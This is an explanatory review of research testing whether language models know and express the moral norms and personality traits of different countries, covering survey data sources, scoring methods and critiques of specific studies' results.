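# Testing language models for moral norms and personality across cultures, and what factual tests of culture miss

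## What the tests measure and the human data behind them

A language model is a computer program that produces text. People in most countries now ask these programs for advice, including about marriage, money, religion and family duty. People in different societies judge these matters differently, so researchers have begun to test whether the models know the moral norms of different countries, what moral positions and personality traits the models themselves express, and whether any of this changes with the country or language of the prompt, which is the text a user types in. In nearly all the tests, researchers ask a model a question and compare its answer with those of human respondents.

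*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing tests examine only whether a model knows a culture's customs, and not whether it knows how a scene feels to someone who grew up with them. The paper gives the example of a scene with white lanterns. In East Asian settings, the scene typically evokes mourning, because white lanterns belong to funeral rites, while people from elsewhere may find it tranquil or even festive. A model could correctly state that white lanterns are used at funerals and still recommend them as decoration for a birthday party in Taipei.

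### Knowledge, default answers and adaptation

Studies in this field ask three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the model knows what people in a given group think. If a researcher asks what share of Indonesians consider homosexuality morally wrong, the reply can be checked against a survey figure. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, gives 93% for 2025. The second question is what the model says by default, when nobody has named a country or a persona. Asked whether homosexuality is wrong, a model might give a reply that would be ordinary in Sweden, where 5% say it is, but this would not show whether it knows the Indonesian figure. The third question is whether the model adapts its answers to the person it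 is addressing, for instance a user who writes in Indonesian or mentions living in Jakarta.

A model could do well on any one of these and badly on the others. They also differ in whether there is a right answer. On knowledge, a model can be right or wrong about a survey figure, but no survey establishes how far a model ought to adapt. The user in Jakarta may be among the 7% who do not call homosexuality wrong, and may be writing for that reason.

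Much of the confusion comes from country prompting, the usual experimental method, in which researchers tell the model to answer for, or as, a person from a named country. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 90 papers in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* and describe the typical design. The researcher adds a cultural context to a question, then compares the replies across contexts and with the reply given without any context. For example, in *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?*, Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025) told models to imagine being someone born and raised in a named country who follows two of its norms. If the answers then move towards the human data for that country, the model has some knowledge of the place and can act on it when told to. The experiment does not test whether the model would do the same for a real user from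 that country without being told.

### How a model's answer becomes a number

Some studies use a model's written replies, and others use the token probabilities from which the replies are generated. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

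A base model has learned only to continue text, from a very large body of it. Given a question, it produces whatever tends to follow such questions, which may well be another question. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on examples of instructions with good replies, and often on ratings of which replies people prefer, so that it answers what the user asked. Its default answer to a moral question therefore reflects the developer's choices as well as the text it learned from.

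Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, used token probabilities to measure models' moral judgements. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, both far older than the models in use in 2026, pairs of sentences such as "In Kenya getting a divorce is right" and "In Kenya getting a divorce is wrong", and compared the probabilities of the last token. The moral score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the model gives "right" a probability of 2% and "wrong" 1%, the score is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. If the probabilities are swapped, it is −0.69. Ramezani and Xu averaged the scores from five such pairs (always or never justifiable, morally good or bad, and so on) so that no single wording would decide the result. They calculated a default score in the same way from sentences that didn't name a country. They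 also asked GPT-3 multiple-choice questions, five times for each topic and country, and averaged the replies.

This kind of score shows which of two English sentences the model gives a higher probability. That is some evidence about Kenyan norms if the training text describes them well. But much of the English text about divorce in Kenya may come from people who are not Kenyan, and the score cannot separate what Kenyans think from what others write about them.

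### Surveys of moral judgement

Most of the human data comes from two surveys and two questionnaires. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started the World Values Survey (WVS) in 1981, and it has been conducted about every five years since. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. In one block of the questionnaire, respondents rate how far each of 19 acts can be justified, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The acts include dodging a fare on public transport, accepting a bribe, divorce, abortion, euthanasia, a man beating his wife, and the death penalty.

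The WVS selects its respondents more carefully than the other sources do. National teams drew probability (random) samples of adult residents in private households, whatever their citizenship. The rules required an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in those with fewer than two million inhabitants, and at least 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China and Russia. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned for fewer than required. Most interviews took place face to face, though some countries, including Canada and the Netherlands, used web questionnaires. Each team had to translate the questions into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population, but speakers of less common languages still had to answer in a second language or not at all.

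Pew's survey of moral attitudes, described in Pew Research Center's *What's morally acceptable?*, is simpler. Pew asked people in 40 countries whether each of eight topics, including affairs, gambling, abortion, alcohol and contraceptives, was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. A researcher who wants one score per country has to give "not a moral issue" a value, and Ramezani and Xu chose 0, halfway between −1 for unacceptable and 1 for acceptable. In France, 47% called extramarital affairs unacceptable, 12% acceptable and about 40% not a moral issue, which gives a score of −0.35. On this scale, a country split evenly between approval and condemnation gets the same score, 0, as a country where everyone says the topic is not a moral issue.

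Ramezani and Xu describe the Pew data as the answers of 100 people per country, questioned in English. Pew's records contradict this. Pew Research Center's *Spring 2013 Survey* (2013) counts 37,653 respondents in 39 countries, and Pew surveyed India, the fortieth, the following winter. National samples in the spring survey ranged from 700 people in Japan and the Czech Republic to 3,226 in China (Pew Research Center, 2013). Interviewers worked by telephone or face to face in local languages. Nigerians, for example, could answer in English, Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. The figure of 100 may be a misreading of tables that give percentages. The human data are much better than Ramezani and Xu's description suggests, but some samples left out parts of the country. The sample in Pakistan excluded areas holding roughly 18% of the population, largely for security reasons, and the one in China excluded Tibet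 and Xinjiang.

The age of the data is a more serious weakness. Pew asked about several of the same behaviours again in 2025, and Evans and colleagues found that the share of people who call divorce morally wrong had fallen from 59% to 30% in Kenya and risen from 53% to 65% in India. A model that had learned Kenyan opinion as it stood in 2025 would look badly mistaken beside the 2013 figures because those figures are out of date. The WVS has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page, so a study that still uses the seventh wave compares models with opinions that are up to nine years old.

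### Questionnaires about moral concerns and personality

The two surveys cover judgements of particular acts, while the Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers the concerns behind such judgements. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced its second version, MFQ-2. The underlying theory is that cultures build very different moral codes on a small set of shared intuitions. For instance, Brahmins in India consider it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Elsewhere the haircut has no moral weight, but people may still recognise the intuition about purity behind the rule.

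MFQ-2 scores six of these concerns:

- care: avoiding emotional or physical damage to another person
- equality: equal treatment and equal outcomes
- proportionality: rewards that match merit or contribution
- loyalty: cooperating with one's own group and competing with others
- authority: deference to legitimate authorities and defence of traditions
- purity: avoiding contamination of body or spirit

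Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements describes them. The first version of the questionnaire treated equality and proportionality as a single concern, fairness. When other researchers tested its short form across 27 countries, it also lacked measurement invariance, meaning that it did not measure the same thing in the same way in every country.

WEIRD in the title stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the societies that most psychology has studied. Atari and colleagues tried to reach beyond these societies and partly succeeded. They first tested 116 candidate statements on people recruited online in the United States and India. They then added 100 Iranians recruited through social media, followed by panels in the United States, Ecuador and China that matched each country's make-up by gender, education and age. The main study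 had 3,902 respondents in 19 populations, about 205 in each. The researchers acknowledge, as PsyPost (2024) reports, that everyone who took part was educated enough to complete a survey online. An Egyptian average on MFQ-2 is therefore an average of online, schooled Egyptians, who may resemble online, schooled Americans more than other Egyptians do.

Two people may both give care the highest score but have different people in mind. The anthropologist Jacob Hickman told Deseret News (2026), in an interview about Pew's figures, that who counts as vulnerable varies with the cultural context.

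For personality, the usual framework is the Big Five, which describes a person by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to worry and to feel bad). Questionnaires built on it ask people to rate statements such as "I talk a lot". Dey and colleagues took their human data from IPIP-NEO, a collection of 307,313 responses to a 120-statement questionnaire of this kind. The United States accounts for 212,625 of these, India for 2,841, South Africa for 927, Brazil for 661, Japan for 398 and Saudi Arabia for 98. No one would choose these sizes for national samples, and Dey and colleagues do not explain how the respondents came to take part. There is little reason to think the 98 Saudis were a random draw from the population, and even if they were, any percentage estimated from them would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

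### Countries and languages as stand-ins for culture

All of these sources sort people by country or national population, as do most studies of models. Nobody can draw a random sample of a culture, because there is no register of its members, so researchers use a stand-in such as country or language. None of the 90 papers classified by Adilazuarda and colleagues explicitly defined culture. Geographical region was the stand-in in 37, language in 35, and 17 used both. Adilazuarda and colleagues consider this a sensible way to get measurements at all, and a study of fifty countries has few obvious alternatives.

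Using language or country as a stand-in for culture hides a good deal. A prompt in Spanish might come from Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles, and a country may have many languages. Pew's interviewers in Uganda worked in English and at least six others. Religions span both languages and countries, and people who share a religion can still disagree. Evans and colleagues report that 40% of Christians in Spain call abortion morally wrong, compared with only 7% of Christians in Sweden. They also find large differences within countries. In Greece, 40% of men but 20% of women say homosexuality is wrong. In Mexico, 70% of adults without a secondary education object to marijuana, compared with 39% of those with one, a gap about as wide as the one between Canada (19%) and France (51%).

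Politics also divides people within a country. UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* warns against treating a country as a culture, and notes that progressives put care and equality first, while conservatives rate loyalty, authority and purity much higher than progressives do. Research on models hardly covers some divisions. Adilazuarda and colleagues observe that researchers choose categories that follow Western debates about diversity, so caste, which matters a great deal in India, seldom comes up. They also note that statements like "people in country X believe Y" leave out how those people explain the belief, which anthropologists try to record through thick description.

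The WVS answers on abortion show how much an average can conceal. In the Egyptian file in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), 809 of 1,200 respondents chose 1, "never justifiable", and the mean among those who gave a number is 2.1. The Dutch file, also in IHSN's survey catalogue, has a more permissive mean of 7.6, but that figure describes very few individual Dutch people. Of the Dutch respondents who gave a number, 38% chose 10 and 22% chose 5 or lower. These figures come from raw counts, without the weights needed to make them estimates for the whole population.

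### Correlation and Wasserstein distance

Most studies score a model in one of two ways. One is correlation, usually Pearson's, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Ramezani and Xu used it to compare a model's moral scores with average human ratings, with one pair of numbers for each topic in each country. Correlation does not reflect the overall level of the scores. If people rate three acts 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is more permissive about all three.

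Wasserstein distance reflects that difference. It is the average amount scores must move to turn one distribution into the other, so a lower figure means a closer match. Turning 2, 3, 4 into 3, 4, 5 moves each score up by one point, so the distance is 1. When both sets have the same number of scores, the distance is the average gap between scores paired in order from lowest to highest. Dey and colleagues used this measure for personality. In their human data, the distance between Americans and Brazilians is 0.31 for openness and 0.85 for conscientiousness, so a model that misses a country's scores by half a point has made an error about as large as some real differences between countries.

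Wasserstein distance also has a weakness, because it compares whole distributions and ignores which score belongs to which act. If people rate three acts 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 4, 3 and 2, the distance is 0, while the correlation is −1. But it does capture differences in spread, which a comparison of averages misses. If a model always answered 8 when asked to reply as a Dutch person about abortion, its average would be within half a point of the Dutch mean, but its Wasserstein distance from the actual Dutch answers would be about 2.1 points on the ten-point scale.

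## Can models estimate the moral norms of different countries?

By 2025 the best-scoring models could reproduce much of the World Values Survey's findings on moral judgement, though less well for countries outside the West. The usual score makes it hard to tell how much of this reflects information about individual countries, because models also score higher for predicting patterns common to almost all countries, such as stronger objections to theft than to divorce.

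### An early test with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Ramezani and Xu set the pattern for many later studies in 2023. Their formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between two last-token probabilities and averages it over five pairs of opposed judgements. With invented probabilities, the calculation for divorce in Kenya looks like this:

| Pair | Approving | Condemning | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| always / never justifiable | 0.2% | 0.4% | −0.69 |
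| morally good / morally bad | 3% | 2% | 0.41 |
| right / wrong | 1% | 2% | −0.69 |
| ethically right / ethically wrong | 10% | 20% | −0.69 |
| ethical / unethical | 0.4% | 0.5% | −0.22 |

The average is −0.38, so this imaginary model leans towards condemnation.

The formula as written does not work properly for the pair in the top row, because both sentences end in "justifiable". It compares the probability of that word after "always" with its probability after "never", and ignores the probabilities of "always" and "never" themselves. A model could give "In Kenya getting a divorce is never" a hundred times the probability of the same phrase ending in "always", and the score would not change. The other four pairs work as intended because the word that carries the judgement comes last.

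Ramezani and Xu compared these scores with the average ratings in 55 WVS countries and 40 Pew countries. Over 1,028 combinations of country and topic in the WVS, GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the human ratings. When the prompt named no country, its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with a separate set of 100 moral ratings from 234 English speakers recruited online. This suggests that GPT-3 had learned the moral norms of English speakers much better than those of the world, but the second test was also easier. The English speakers rated statements such as "You should not kill people", on which nearly everyone agrees, while the WVS asks about divorce and euthanasia. Within the WVS, GPT-3's scores also matched the ratings from rich Western countries better than those from other countries.

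A separate test measured whether a model's scores vary more between countries on topics that countries disagree about a lot, such as homosexuality, than on topics they disagree about very little, such as stealing. GPT-3's scores showed no significant relationship to actual disagreement, and they varied more between countries on stealing than on abortion. The much smaller GPT-2 Medium reached a correlation of 0.73. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) later ran the same test on GPT-2 Medium with the same survey and got −0.20.

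The wording of the prompts probably explains the reversal. Mohammadi and colleagues averaged two versions of each sentence, the original and one that began "People in Kenya believe". Ramezani and Xu had also tried the second version, which gave GPT-2 Medium a correlation of −0.36. The same change cut GPT-3's main WVS result from 0.41 to 0.08, although its Pew result rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54. Adding "People in Kenya believe" would not remove any knowledge of what Kenyans think of divorce, so either GPT-3 had little such knowledge or this method measures it poorly.

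Ramezani and Xu also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the survey, training it further on sentences made from individual respondents' answers, such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable." On combinations of country and topic that were not in the training sentences, its correlation with the WVS rose from 0.27 to 0.83. But its correlation with the English speakers' ratings fell from 0.80 to 0.71.

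The 0.83 correlation is less impressive than it looks because the training sentences covered every country and every topic, though not every combination of the two. The correlation was only 0.51 when the researchers withheld whole topics, and 0.76 when they withheld eleven countries. The second result doesn't necessarily show that the model can infer the morals of unfamiliar places, because a model that has learned how 44 countries rate nineteen acts can do quite well on eleven more by repeating those ratings.

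### Why a high correlation can hide ignorance of countries

A correlation over all countries and topics at once mixes knowledge of which acts people generally condemn with knowledge of which countries condemn them more. Suppose that, on a scale from −1 to 1, people in one country rate divorce 0.6 and theft −0.8, and people in another rate them 0.4 and −0.9. A model that gives divorce 0.5 and theft −0.9 in both countries misses the differences between them. Its correlation with the human ratings is still 0.99, because the gap between divorce and theft is much larger than the gaps between the countries.

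One remedy is to rerun the test without naming any country and see how much the score drops. Ramezani and Xu did this and reported the results in an appendix.

| Model and method | WVS, no country | WVS, country named | Pew, no country | Pew, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, token probabilities | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3, token probabilities | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
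| GPT-3, multiple choice | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

Naming the country hardly helped on the WVS. A model could get most of GPT-3's 0.41 without being given the country's name, and GPT-2 Large did slightly worse with it. Naming the country helped much more on Pew's topics, which is the best evidence in the study that these models had learned something about countries. Countries differ more on Pew's topics than on the WVS's, so a country's name is more informative there. Memorization may also have helped, since GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from Pew's website, though its scores and its ranking of countries did not match Pew's figures.

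The human ratings also provide a baseline for judging a model's correlation. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the variance of country ratings within a WVS topic (their average squared distance from the topic's mean) is 0.075 on average. They also give the world average for five of the topics and for the whole list, which implies that the variance between the topics' averages is at least 0.024. Using the nineteen topics' world averages as the predictions for every country would therefore give a correlation with the ratings of at least the square root of 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.075), or about 0.5. GPT-3 scored below that. A pooled correlation of 0.5 is therefore not enough to show that a model can distinguish one country's norms from another's.

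A better test is to check, one topic at a time, whether the model ranks the countries correctly. The model in the divorce and theft example would fail this test because it gives both countries the same score.

### Higher scores from newer models

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, extended the method to about twenty models. On the WVS, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.54 and GPT-4o 0.50. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had 0.04, and its older Llama 2 70B had −0.33, which means it tended to rate acts as more acceptable in countries where people condemned them. The researchers scored the Llama models by token probabilities but asked the OpenAI models for a number directly, so the comparison is partly between methods and doesn't establish that OpenAI's models knew more about the world's morals.

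Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), from the same group at Utrecht University, then used both methods on twenty models in *EvalMORAAL*. To get a rating, they told each model that it was a moral philosopher and asked it to recall the main norms about the topic in the named country, reason about whether the behaviour is acceptable there, and finish with a number from −1 to 1. They averaged five replies. On the WVS, Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 0.90, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Pro both scored 0.89, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored lowest at 0.67. Asking for a number gave a better fit than token probabilities for every model, by an average of 0.10 on the WVS and 0.17 on Pew.

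These results are far higher than both Ramezani and Xu's and the group's own earlier ones. GPT-4o rose from 0.50 to 0.89 on the same survey. The researchers asked it for a number both times, so the extra steps in the prompt and the averaging may explain the rise. They don't explain why Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.04 to 0.66, because both of its scores came from token probabilities on nearly the same sentences. Neither study explains this difference, and until someone does, no single figure can be treated as a measure of what a model knows.

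Part of the problem is how the two studies treat missing answers. The earlier one replaced them with 0 before averaging, on a scale that starts at 1. If a tenth of a country's respondents decline to answer and the rest average 5, the country's rating drops to 4.5, because not answering is treated as the strongest possible condemnation. *EvalMORAAL* replaces missing answers with 0 after converting the scale so that 0 is the midpoint, which makes a refusal count as a moderate opinion. It also compares models with people on all 1,045 possible combinations of country and topic, whereas Ramezani and Xu had data for 1,028. The other 17 are probably questions that the survey did not ask in some countries, which *EvalMORAAL* would count as neutral opinions.

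The error figures in *EvalMORAAL* are also hard to believe. The twenty models rated terrorism −0.91 on average, but their average error on terrorism ranged from 0.37 among the strongest models to 0.59 among the weakest. Because no rating can be lower than −1, errors that large would require the human ratings of terrorism to average roughly −0.6 or higher, which would mean people consider terrorism about as justifiable as the typical act on the list. If both figures describe the same scores, there is probably a mistake in the data or the calculation.

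Even so, 0.90 is too high to come from general knowledge of the topics alone. A list of each topic's world average would reach 0.90 only if those averages varied more than four times as much as countries vary within a topic, which the published averages make unlikely. Claude 3 Opus probably also used a good deal of information about how countries differ. A run without country names would have shown how much, but the main results don't include one.

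Averaged over all twenty models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others. One possible reason is that the models have less information about non-Western countries. Another is that a model could do well in the West by ranking the nineteen acts in the same Western order for every country, even without information about particular Western countries. Ramezani and Xu found that European and North American ratings correlate at 0.94, so one ranking would serve for both. Differences in the range of ratings also contribute to the gap. An error of half a point disturbs the order of the acts much more in a country where most ratings lie between 1 and 3 than in one where they run from 1 to 8. The same error therefore lowers the correlation more in strict countries than in permissive ones, and more of the strict countries lie outside the West.

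*The Culture Within* (2026) avoids mixing topics and countries by comparing countries directly. It measures how far apart two countries are in a model's internal numerical representations and how far apart their answers are in the WVS. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlation between the two distances ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, depending on the model. Geographic distance alone has a correlation of 0.25 with the survey distances. So the models' representations partly match the survey, some of them much better than geographic distance does, but even a correlation of 0.54 leaves most of the variation in the survey distances unexplained.

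### Telling a model to answer as someone from a country

The studies above ask the model what people in a country think, or compare sentences about them. A prompt can also ask the model to answer as a respondent from that country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) tried this with five GPT models and survey data from 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the later GPT versions, naming a national identity brought the answers closer to those of local people in 71–81% of countries.

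Unlike most of the correlation studies, this design compares each country-prompted answer with the model's default answer. The result is encouraging, but naming the country did not help in a fifth or more of the countries. The count of countries that improved also does not show how much the model's answers changed. A model could move slightly towards the Egyptian answers and still be closer to the Dutch ones.

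In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) asked six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) to respond to the 36 statements about moral concerns in MFQ-2. The models role-played people from each of the 19 populations in Atari and colleagues' main study, 50 times per population. They were small and large versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the French company Mistral's models. Münker concludes that the models' answers differ less between cultures than human answers do, and that the models represent Western countries better than others.

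Münker's own tables support neither conclusion well. Münker tested the effect of the named country with an analysis of variance, which checks whether answers for different countries differ by more than repeated answers for the same country do. Münker writes that most of these tests found no significant difference. In the table, that is true of Mistral 7B, which shows a significant difference on only two of the 36 statements. The other five models show one on most statements (21 for each Llama model, 32 for the large Mistral, and 34 and 33 for the small and large Qwen). A significant difference may still be tiny or go in the wrong direction, but these models did respond to the country's name.

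The evidence on Western countries is no clearer. Averaged over the six models, the closest match to human answers is South Africa, followed by Belgium and Nigeria. Japan is by far the worst match, and Ireland and New Zealand are worse than Egypt or Kenya. The distances are also suspect. Münker describes them as mean absolute differences on a scale from 1 to 5, which cannot exceed 4, yet the table gives 4.79 for Mistral 7B answering as an Egyptian and 4.34 for Llama 3.3 70B answering as a Japanese person, so these figures cannot be what the label describes. The safest finding is that a larger model was not reliably better. The small Qwen came closer to the human answers than the large one, while the reverse was true for Mistral.

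Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues also report homogenisation in five small models. The variance between countries in the models' moral scores was 0.004 to 0.021, compared with 0.075 for people in the WVS. This is also weak evidence, because scores made from token probabilities share no unit with survey ratings, and the size of their variance depends on how one converts the scale.

### Moral concerns in 48 countries

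The largest study of this question is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), which Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries who answered the MFQ-2 questionnaire online. Graham and Atari had helped develop that questionnaire. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. This corrects for having too many young respondents, for instance, but not for leaving out people without internet access.

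They then asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would rate each statement, from 1 to 5. This tests knowledge directly, since the model does not have to play anyone. Ten repetitions of 36 statements for 48 countries make 17,280 answers, and the full set of 103,680 is six times that. Similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro followed. All of these models are much older than those in use in December 2026.

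The researchers measured the model's overall error for each country using Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of its squared errors on the six moral concerns. A model that is half a point off on all six has a distance of about 1.2. By this measure, the estimates were worst for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

The models overestimated moral concern in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to exaggerate concern for care and authority in Western countries. They underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernised ones.

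Two further experiments tested whether the result depended on the English prompts or on MFQ-2. In the first, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of the non-Western populations. The second experiment used a questionnaire from a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which treats morality as seven strategies for cooperating, such as helping family and returning favours. The pattern was the same in data from 63 countries in 29 languages.

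These results are strong evidence that the tested models misjudged non-Western countries in a consistent direction. The models' estimates are not good enough to replace respondents, a use some social scientists have proposed. The study is better evidence on this point than the correlation studies, because an error measured in points on the questionnaire's own scale does not shrink when a model knows only which statements are popular everywhere.

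### Stereotypes or homogenisation?

The researchers call the errors stereotyping. People often overestimate the good qualities of groups like their own and underestimate those of other groups. Dolan explains that the researchers suspected models trained mostly on Western text would do the same. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail says the models portray less WEIRD nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are".

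Homogenisation would produce much the same errors. Suppose Nigerians average 4.4 on purity and Canadians 2.8 (invented numbers), and a model answers 3.6 for both. It underestimates the Nigerians by 0.8 and overestimates the Canadians by 0.8, although it treats them alike. This is a serious possibility because, in the 19 populations of Atari and colleagues' study, purity was the concern most closely tied to cultural differences, and people in less WEIRD societies endorsed it more, as PsyPost reports. Any model whose estimates for different countries are too close to the average will therefore underestimate how strongly Moroccans endorse purity.

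Ramezani and Xu's results with GPT-3 can also be read as a pull towards the middle. In countries outside the rich West, GPT-3 overestimated how acceptable people find abortion, euthanasia and casual sex. In rich Western countries, it underestimated how acceptable people find homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage.

A pull toward a common middle explains less well why GPT-3 overestimated the acceptability of political violence and wife-beating outside the rich West. Nearly all countries condemn wife-beating and their ratings hardly differ, so pulling those ratings together would change little. It seems more likely that GPT-3 learned an association in its training text between such violence and certain parts of the world, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a stereotype. But Ramezani and Xu list only overestimates for the poorer and non-Western group and underestimates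 for the rich Western one, so GPT-3 may also have overestimated the acceptability of wife-beating in Sweden, for example.

Other parts of the 48-country results fit neither explanation neatly. An earlier abstract of *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* reports that the models generally overestimated care and underestimated purity. That looks like a bias in the models' estimates for all countries, perhaps towards their own default answers. A common Western stereotype of Morocco or Indonesia also exaggerates how much people there care about purity and tradition, whereas the models underestimated purity.

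Part of the error may come from how people use rating scales rather than from their moral views. People in some countries choose the top of a scale more readily than people in others, so a model could capture Nigerians' values correctly and still estimate 4 where the average Nigerian answer is closer to 5.

Atari told Dolan that estimates may be more accurate for countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. This fits the idea that a model gives a general answer when it has little local writing to draw on. But it is only a correlation, and such countries are also richer and more Western.

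A simple regression could separate the explanations. For each moral concern, it would fit a line to the models' estimates for the 48 countries plotted against the human averages. A slope of 1 means that the estimated differences between countries are the right size. A slope between 0 and 1 means homogenisation, a slope above 1 means that the estimates exaggerate real differences, and a negative slope means that they reverse the order of the countries. If the line has the right slope but lies too high or too low, the estimates are off by the same amount for every country. The direction of the errors and the Euclidean distances cannot distinguish these cases. On the evidence so far, homogenisation combined with a general tilt towards care and away from purity would account for most of what the researchers found. The case for stereotypes in the ordinary sense rests mainly on GPT-3's errors about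 violence.

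## The moral answers models give themselves, and how the prompt language changes them

When the prompt names no country, the models tested so far give moral answers closest to those of northern Europeans and people in English-speaking countries. Within Europe, their answers are closer to those of richer, better-educated and less religious people. Asking in another language changes the answers, but doesn't reliably move them closer to the opinions of that language's speakers.

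### Survey questions and requests for advice

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, 55 WVS questions chosen because countries disagree most on them. In the survey version, the model had to pick the option that best represented its view, five times per question. In the advice version, each question became a personal problem. For example, the question about homosexuality became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son has just come out. The grandparents want the parent to make clear that this is wrong, and the parent's wife wants to support the son.

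The survey answers correlated best with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th of 89 countries at 0.77, and Libya came last at 0.28.

Pourdavood gives more weight to another finding, that on 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, the model's answer lay outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. For example, it gave homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood concludes that the model takes positions that no human population holds. But this compares a single respondent with averages. A country can average 10 only if everyone there answers 10, so a person who answers 10 is also above every country's average. Such people are common, as the Dutch answers on abortion show. Extreme answers on so many questions at once may well be rare among people, but the study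 cannot show this because it does not compare the model with individuals.

The model's survey answers and its advice probably agree in direction, but nobody has shown that they agree in strength. Pourdavood describes the model's values as consistent across the two formats but gives no figure for the agreement. A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4 scored each piece of advice on the ten-point WVS scale and never gave more than 9. The advice about the gay son therefore scored 9 at most, inside the range of national averages, whereas the survey answer fell outside it. The copy may have avoided the ends of the scale, as Pourdavood suggests, or the advice may have been milder. Of the 715 pieces of advice, 61% presented several views and leaned towards one, 30% made a clear recommendation, and 3.5% left the matter to the user's own values or culture.

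Naming the user's country made little difference. Pourdavood added "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of twelve countries to each request for advice. The score changed in only 138 of 545 comparisons with World Values Survey data, and 83 of those changes were towards the named country's average. Country prompting changed GPT models' answers much more, but with that method the model is told to answer as an Egyptian, for example, rather than to advise one.

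Without the survey instruction, the model's refusals rose from 15% to 44%, but its answers changed less. On the 33 questions it answered both with and without the instruction, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.98. Pourdavood suspects that the answers come from the "constitution" of the title, a written set of principles that Anthropic uses in training. But the study covers only Anthropic's models, so it cannot separate the constitution's effect from that of the training text or of human ratings.

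### Fit to individual Europeans

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared models with individuals, using the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to the European Social Survey of 2023–24. The models they tested are much newer than most in this field, and include OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. The researchers count ten models, but two are the same Mistral model at different reasoning settings. Each model answered 47 questions in English on matters such as trust, climate change, gay rights and personal values. The researchers asked each question 20 times and used the most frequent answer.

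To score the fit on one question, they divide the gap between the person's answer and the model's by the number of answer options, and subtract the result from 1. If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. They then average the scores over all questions to get one score for each pair of person and model.

On the questions that every model answered, average fit ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest and Mistral Large second, but Wightman and colleagues note that both tended to choose the middle of the scale. A model can get a high average this way because an answer of 3 on a five-point scale is at most two points from any other answer, so it scores at least 0.6, while an answer of 5 can score as low as 0.2.

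The differences between groups are more informative. Fit was best in Sweden and worst in Bulgaria, a gap of 0.09, or almost half a point per question on a five-point scale. It was about 0.05 higher for Protestants than for Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and 0.04 higher for people who felt most comfortable on their household income than for those who felt least comfortable. Fit also rose with education. The gap between women and men was only 0.01.

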